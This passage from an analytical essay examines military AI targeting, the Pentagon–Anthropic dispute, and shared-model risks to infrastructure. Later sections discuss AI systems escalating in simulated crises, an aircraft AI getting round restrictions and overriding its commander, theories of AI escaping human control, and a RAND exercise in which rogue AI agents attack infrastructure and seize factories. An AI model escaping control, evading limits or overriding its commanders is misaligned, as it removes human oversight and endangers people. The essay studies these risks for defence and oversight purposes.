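One officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, to review them all. At an hour each, the review would take more than 4,600 shifts. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking the target's sex would remove only the women among them. Even when a name is correct, the army has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage for a strike to be lawful, and it cannot do that from a score.

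The independent examination that the military describes is the right safeguard, but nobody could carry it out in 20 seconds. Logs of how long each officer took and which original sources they opened would largely establish what happened. An army that uses such a tool should keep these logs and give them to investigators it does not command.

### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

The US government is pushing its armed forces to adopt AI faster. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered them to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects. One project, Agent Network, develops AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the damage. Another project, Open Arsenal, aims to turn technical intelligence into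 weapons within hours instead of years.

The memorandum calls for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Suppose testers run one copy of a new model for all 30 days without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, those 720 hours show only that the model fails dangerously less than once every 240 hours. Testers can run more copies, but they then face the problem of shared conditions. The memorandum also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast adoption, and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

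The Pentagon's AI-acceleration strategy openly judges that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". That judgment is defensible for office work, where staff can correct a bad draft, but poor for target nomination, where haste can kill the wrong people and an enemy can exploit a flaw that nobody has tested for. A single deadline for every use ignores that difference. Defense One criticised the strategy more bluntly in the title of its 2026 article, *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy*.

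Funding will depend partly on how much people use each system. One official told Vincent that staff had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. This rule teaches people to use the tools, but it also raises the usage figures whether or not the work improves. Counting the errors that staff caught would be more informative.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

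The memorandum also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts and to use models that have no policies limiting lawful military applications. Anthropic, whose Claude models the government and military had used since 2024, refused. It wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's final offer. Pentagon officials answered that both exclusions contain many grey areas and that they could not argue individual cases with a private company, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). In their view, the military's own standards determine how it uses the tools it has bought.

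Anthropic's worry is easiest to understand for surveillance. Much of the law dates from a time when no agency had the staff to read everything it could lawfully collect, so the law may permit far more than legislators imagined. The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters. Legislation could address both concerns because it would bind all suppliers and commanders.

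On 27 February, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. The label normally applies to companies from hostile countries. Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

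| Court | Law | Result | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California, 27 August | Title 10, section 3252 | For Anthropic | The law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the designation was retaliation for the company's public statements |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one | The law covers a risk from "any person", with no need for hostile intent |

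Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the difference between the laws, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) compares the rulings. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the appeals court found it sufficient for upholding the exclusion that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

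The ruling lets the Pentagon treat a model's possible refusal as a security risk. Commanders have reason to fear a tool that stops working during an operation. But Gubrud's point about soldiers who sometimes refuse also applies here. If an army wants a model that never refuses, it needs people with enough time and information to object instead.

Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They argued that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons later, and that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing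 Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published two days later, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

Replacing Claude took longer than Hegseth's six-month deadline. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran. On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped. Whichever account of Maven is right, an army should practise working without a particular model before a court, a supplier or a minister takes it away.

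OpenAI, which gained military work during the dispute, says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These limits resemble the ones Anthropic wanted. How much they restrict the Pentagon depends on who decides what "direct" or "high-stakes" means in a given operation.

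### Language models in simulated crises

People who use an AI system to summarise a crisis may also ask it what to do. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models of the time as leaders of imaginary countries. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no conflict.

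The researchers gave each action a score for escalation:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| No change | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

All five models escalated in some simulations, often in ways that were hard to predict. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to about 26 even when the simulation began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent choices came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

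These results are weak evidence of what a current model would do in a real crisis. The models tested are obsolete, and a short text with a menu of 27 actions resembles a game. A model may choose a nuclear attack because the menu offers one, or because dramatic escalation is common in the stories and strategic studies it learned from. No human players faced the same scenarios, so the scores do not show whether people would have escalated less. The simulations also gave the models full authority, whereas a real adviser's proposals would pass through ministers and generals.

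The experiment is more useful as a design for tests. An army could run a proposed adviser through thousands of simulated crises, changing the wording and the order of the options to see whether its advice changes. It should look at the worst outcomes as well as the average, because a model that chose de-escalation 99 times and a nuclear attack once would still have a peaceful-looking average of about −1.4 on this scale.

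### An imagined combat aircraft run by AGI

Salmon, Baber and colleagues (2024) studied an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an AGI. They used the broken-links method from the MILTON study and a broken-nodes method, in which analysts map a system's purposes, functions and equipment, then consider what happens if each one fails.

They identified five categories of risk. The examples here are invented:

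- Sub-optimal performance: the aircraft mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle in heavy rain.
- Goal alignment: the aircraft, told to protect a convoy, attacks every car that comes near it.
- Super-intelligence: it finds a way round a restriction that its designers thought complete.
- Over-control: it takes decisions that its commander meant to keep.
- Enfeeblement: crews lose the skill to plan a mission or question its choice of target.

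Salmon and colleagues think existing defence design processes can handle most of the performance risks, but conventional safety management has not had to deal with goal alignment or super-intelligence. They call for controls on developers, inside the AGI and in the wider organisation. As with MILTON, the risks are listed without probabilities, so the five categories are best used as a checklist, and testing how accurately the aircraft identifies vehicles covers only part of one category.

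Intelligence analysts could also suffer enfeeblement, the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in plant operators, if software labels every image before they learn to interpret images themselves.

### Rules on autonomous and nuclear weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

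The directive covers weapons, so software that only proposes targets can fall outside it. Senior officials may have to review a missile that selects its own target, but they may not have to review a language model that puts the same target on a list for an officer to approve. If the officer approves it in 20 seconds, their judgement may have added little. The directive should cover any system whose output names a person or place to attack. European armies have a similar gap to fill, since the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

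The nuclear powers have gone further for nuclear weapons, but only in political statements. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" in the 2022 commitment matters because it covers the warnings and assessments that reach a leader. A president with six minutes to act on an AI system's assessment still makes the decision, but may have no way to question the assessment.

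None of these commitments includes a way to check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have to examine secret command software to find out whether it included an AI system, and the software could change after they left. Governments could more easily agree to discuss how each side confirms a warning, because each gains when its rival is less likely to mistake something harmless, such as sunlight, for an attack.

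### Oversight at each step

A reasonable minimum for an intelligence service would be:

| Step | What the AI system may do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Suggest where to look | A commander approves the questions, and lawyers approve any collection on the country's own citizens |
| Collection | Schedule sensors within approved limits | Auditors compare what the service collected with what it had permission to collect |
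| Processing | Label, translate and flag without approval | Testers plant images of known threats and decoys |
| Analysis | Draft assessments | Every claim links to its source, and a rival team works without the draft |
| Dissemination | Draft briefs | An analyst signs each brief and separates facts from inferences |
| Targeting | List the evidence for and against | A lawyer reviews the case, and a named commander decides whether to use force |

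Testers have to plant images because random checks would almost never find a missed threat. In the earlier example, the detector leaves about 999,000 images unflagged, and on average only one in ten such batches contains a real threat.

Tracing claims to their sources guards against reports that only seem to confirm one another. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories depended heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. If five reports repeat what one informant said, a language model could easily summarise them as five confirmations. An analyst who can follow each claim back to its origin will see that they all come from the same person.

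A rival team should start from the original material and reach its own conclusion before it reads the AI system's. This is too much work to do for every report, so a service could reserve it for assessments that might lead to an attack or a war, plus a random sample of others. If the two conclusions differ, the commander should see both.

Legal review has to keep up with software updates. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful, though neither the United States nor Israel has joined it. A review of one model provides little information about its replacement a month later. Lawyers could approve a standard set of tests that each new version must pass, and examine the system again if its use changes.

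Secrecy makes outside checks harder, so legislators need their own access. US law already requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees fully and currently informed. For AI systems, the committees should also have staff with security clearance who can choose which logged cases to review. These staff need to see how long officers spent on each decision, how many alerts were false, how often commanders overruled the system and what limits the supplier's contract contains. The committees could publish yearly totals without revealing targets.

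## What happens when several sectors depend on the same AI models

If a power company, a bank and a city all rent the same general AI model, one faulty update could stop their AI systems at once or leave them all acting on the same bad judgement, even if each oversees its own systems well. Their fallback plans could then fail too, because the bank's plan assumes that it has electricity, and the power company's plan assumes that its engineers can phone one another and buy fuel. A regulator who inspects only banks would be unlikely to notice that the other sectors depend on the same model.

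### The arithmetic of shared faults

When one fault disables several supposedly independent systems, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Take three safeguards that each fail once in every 1,000 times somebody needs them. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion times. Now let *p* be each safeguard's chance of failing and *β* the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all three, such as a supplier's update. Then

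chance that all three fail ≈ *β·p* + ((1 − *β*)·*p*)³

If 5% of failures are shared, all three safeguards fail together about once in 20,000 times, which is 50,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. Almost all of that risk comes from shared failures, so a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. Cutting the shared failures from 5% to 0.5% would lower the risk to one in 200,000. The formula is crude, since a real fault might disable two safeguards and spare the third, but it gives owners a reason to look for shared causes before buying more equipment.

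### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small configuration file. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. The new file made the software look for a 21st input value where only 20 existed, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing every time they started, and staff had to repair them one at a time.

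Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty file affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. But many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals that all used the same security software. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since adopted staged releases.

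Some banks kept operating because their staff could still work by hand. Tellers' computers failed in at least two of JPMorgan's New York branches, but customers there could make manual transactions with the tellers, according to Zonebourse's *JPMorgan déclare que la majorité des distributeurs automatiques de billets fonctionnent normalement*. A faulty AI model could be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because it could go on giving plausible answers in three sectors for days.

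Spare equipment can spread a fault, as two US outages in November 2026 showed. On 12 November, extra traffic exposed a defect in Microsoft's network gateway servers while about 14% of their capacity was already out of use. Microsoft's systems redirected traffic from failing servers to the rest, until more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to International Business Times' *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). The next day, a fault in the air traffic control network grounded flights nationwide. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that the fault at times affected both primary and backup lines across 17 of the 22 regional centres. A technician had forced through the installation of a router, and the router flooded the network with messages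 over a backup line, according to the preliminary analysis in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

Officials and company leaders say the two outages were unrelated, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*, and investigators have found no evidence that AI caused either. The Microsoft failure still matters to anyone who plans to switch AI suppliers in an emergency. If three suppliers share the work equally and one fails, each of the others immediately needs 50% more capacity, or the switch could make them fail too.

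### Whether AI models can check one another

One simple safeguard for an AI system is to have a second copy of the same model check its work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small models that answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. At that rate, if a model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, a wrong answer would still get through about once in every 1,400 answers.

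Jin and colleagues also had each model judge wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model had written them. After they adjusted for each model's general leniency, its odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. Asking the model to solve the problem again without seeing its earlier answer helped little, because in 79% of cases it made the same or a compatible error. A larger model that checks a switching plan may do much better than small models reading scans, but its owner would have to measure that.

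Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and also found more overlap among more accurate models. This is a problem for overseers, who are likely to rely more on AI checkers as models improve and their errors become harder for people to find.

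Some wrong answers are tempting to everybody, so models can share errors more often than random guessing would predict. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models, shared failure was still above chance, and it was about half as high in the most diverse pairs as in the least diverse. They measured diversity by how much a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since shared patterns compress well. A buyer could therefore test which models differ instead of relying on brand names.

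Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted. Averaging forecasts has a similar weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people. If the three models' errors are of similar size, averaging their forecasts cuts the typical error by about 8%, compared with 32% for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

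A different model can still be a useful reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. One review by the model that wrote the originals plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using a different model. The mixed pair still missed 43% of the errors, and the study is a single-author preprint with some unverified records.

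Asking a different question seems more promising than gathering more opinions on the same one. Jin and colleagues propose a method in which the model identifies one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative. A fresh session examines only that detail, without seeing either answer, and the model must decide based on that session's report. The method's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best alternative in the study. A grid company could go further and have ordinary software calculate the current on each line under the proposed plan, since that software does not share the model's error patterns.

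Shared judgements can also hurt people even when no system fails. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers hiring for the same job. Each employer picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people randomly. Some of those applicants probably suited the job poorly. But a person whom one model misjudges could be refused a loan, a flat and a benefit in the same month, and each refusal would make the others seem justified.

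### A cascade from electricity to payments to city services

Suppose that on a winter evening, a city's grid company, largest bank and emergency dispatchers are all using agents built on the same model. All three installed a new version that afternoon, and it handles unusual data badly.

| Time | What happens | Fallback that would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | The grid agent overestimates the spare capacity at a substation, which overloads, and a third of the city loses power | A limiter with its own current sensors |
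| 17:10 | Shops without power can't take cards; elsewhere the bank's agent mistakes the sudden change in spending for fraud and holds thousands of payments | Card terminals that store small payments, and simple fraud rules in place of the agent |
| 18:30 | Filling stations can't take payment, traffic signals are dark, and the dispatch agent sends ambulances down blocked roads | A fuel reserve for emergency vehicles, and dispatchers who can work by radio |
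| 20:00 | Repair crews are stuck in traffic and mobile phone masts run out of battery, so the power stays off | Crews stationed near substations, with radios and a restart plan that needs no AI |

By eight o'clock the failure has spread back to the power company, which now needs the services that its own blackout stopped. A long blackout could cause much of this without any AI. The shared model makes things worse by causing new errors at the bank and the dispatch centre while they are already under strain.

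Some of these fallbacks are cheap. If 100,000 customers each spend $50 through terminals that store payments until the network returns, and banks never collect 2% of the money, the loss is $100,000. But a fallback stops failures from spreading only if it doesn't need anything that has already failed. A terminal that stores payments still needs a charged battery, and telephone failures hampered the restart after the Iberian blackout.

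### Why switching off becomes expensive

Officials who suspect a fault in a shared model have to decide whether to switch it off before they are sure. If *q* is the chance that the model is about to cause a loss *L*, and switching it off costs *C*, they should do so when

*q* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion. While every service still has trained staff and a working fallback, switching off the model might cost $1 million, so a 0.1% chance of disaster is enough to justify it. If the fallbacks have decayed and switching off would cost $500 million, officials should wait until they think disaster is more likely than not, and early warnings are seldom clear enough to show that.

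An organisation can lose the ability to operate without AI even if nobody makes a bad decision. A grid company might start with 30 people who can run the control room unaided and need 20 of them to cover its shifts. If three leave each year and the company trains no replacements, it falls below 20 in the fourth year. It may also have closed the old control room to save rent. If a bank and a water company have done the same, all three may plan to call back retired staff without having made sure that these people would come.

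Societies give up some manual skills safely. Hardly anyone today could run a telephone exchange by hand, and nobody proposes to train people for it. Giving up a skill is reasonable when the replacement is well understood and several separately designed versions are in service. An AI model that its supplier replaces every few months doesn't meet that standard.

### Apollo Research's "state of vulnerability"

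Stix and colleagues argue that decisions like these will eventually leave society in a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system needs only one more trigger to escape human control. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems keep gaining abilities, including those that would help them escape control.
2. Economic and strategic pressure leads owners to use them in riskier places, with more affordances and permissions.
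3. Eventually some system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself.
4. A trigger then arrives. It may be misaligned aims or a "pure malfunction", meaning an ordinary fault.
5. Nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction in its whole working life, so people should assume that control will fail unless safeguards keep holding it back.

The last step is a reasonable planning rule but a weak prediction. If the chance of a disaster stayed at 1% a year, the total chance would reach about 40% over 50 years, but if safety work halved the yearly chance each year, the total would never exceed 2%. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities and describe this part of their work as speculative. They also note that any change to a model or its permissions changes the risk, which makes steady improvement harder to count on.

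The role of pure malfunction is also doubtful. The example given is a rare string of characters that made older language models produce nonsensical answers. Most faults of that kind make a system useless rather than uncontrollable. A faulty system could do great damage only if it had wide access and no independent limiter, and owners can still refuse to create that combination. The premise about pressure is better supported, since companies already loosen restrictions to get more out of AI.

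### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system does what its owner wants. They claim that economies and states serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This can't be the whole explanation, because pensioners do little paid work and still have votes and legal rights. But their right to vote dates from a time when governments could not function without most of their citizens.

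Kulveit and colleagues next assume that AI will replace people in most of these roles because it becomes cheaper and competitors adopt it. People will keep some jobs, either because the law reserves them for people or because customers prefer a human. If AI still replaces people in most roles, a government could raise its revenue from a few AI companies and would have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil. Norway is a counterexample because it stayed a democracy after finding oil, though it still needed its workers.

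The most important premise here is that losses of influence in different parts of society reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for looser rules, and AI-written media can change what voters ask for, so the institutions that should correct a problem also weaken. The same links could help people resist. Courts can overrule ministries, and voters could use AI advisers to find out who gains from a new law.

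Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become permanent. This is the least supported part of their argument, because it requires every correction to fail, over decades, in every country that matters. It is easier to believe that people's influence over the whole system would shrink, which could happen even if each regulator approved a sensible handover in its own sector.

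### RAND's crisis exercise

RAND, a US research organisation, has tested how officials might respond if control failed suddenly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president.

In the opening turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and no one knows their goals.

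Participants struggled most with attribution. If China had attacked, they wanted a forceful response that would deter further moves, but if the agents were acting alone, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and they could not prepare for both. A delay in identifying the attacker is realistic, since OpenAI needed four days to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, even though it had the records.

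Participants also lacked much of what they needed to act:

- a way to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything
- a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first
- estimates of the harm that emergency measures would do
- communications that the agents could not have compromised
- backups for services such as finance, food and health care
- experts who could analyse an unknown AI system quickly, most of whom work for AI companies

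They did find some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and better defending critical infrastructure. In two of the runs they discussed what civilians should do. Some wanted to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

The exercise doesn't measure how likely such a crisis is. RAND wrote the scenario to be about loss of control, so it makes sense that participants asked for tools against it. They didn't have those tools in any run, so nobody knows whether they would have helped. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants have some of them. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those officials took part in the same run. Still, officials can check today whether they have a list of what to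 disconnect, and lacking one is a gap even if the scenario never happens.

### Oversight that no single regulator can supply

Such a list could come from a register of dependencies. Every operator of an essential service would report which model and version it uses, where the model runs, who supplies the limiter, and how long the service can continue without AI. The register has to include indirect dependence, because a bank that doesn't use a model itself may still depend on it through its payment contractor. Officials could then find out within minutes which services would stop if a given model failed. Attackers would value the same information, so the government should store it offline and let few people see all of it.

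Before relying on several suppliers for safety, regulators should check that their models fail in different ways. They could give the models the same faulty switching plans or fraudulent payments and count how often they miss the same ones. They could also require backup suppliers to prove that they have spare capacity. Using different suppliers would mean that some operators have to use a weaker model. Staggering updates is less disruptive. If the power company installs a new version in one week, the banks in the next and the hospitals in the one after, a fault that appears quickly will hit one sector while the others can still help.

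Joint shutdown drills reveal problems that separate drills miss. A power company, a hospital and a water company may each pass a separate drill by renting emergency generators from the same firm, even if its 20 generators could not supply all three at once. A region could begin with a planned four-hour drill in which every essential service works without its AI system, and later hold one at night without notice. Staff should be able to end a drill immediately if anyone is in danger.

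One authority also needs power to act across sectors when a shared model fails. It should be able to stop an update, order services to switch to their fallback modes and demand the supplier's records. Sector regulators would keep their ordinary duties, since they know what a shutdown would do to a hospital or a payment system. Participants in RAND's exercise pointed out that many machines come from foreign companies, so the authority would need agreements with other governments before a crisis. Some also suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case operators can no longer control them through software.

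Such an authority could do great harm by switching off a model that was working properly. Its orders should therefore expire after, say, 72 hours unless a court or an elected body renews them, and it should publish its reasons afterwards. The officials who would give these orders should take part in the joint drills, so that they know how long each service can last without its AI system.
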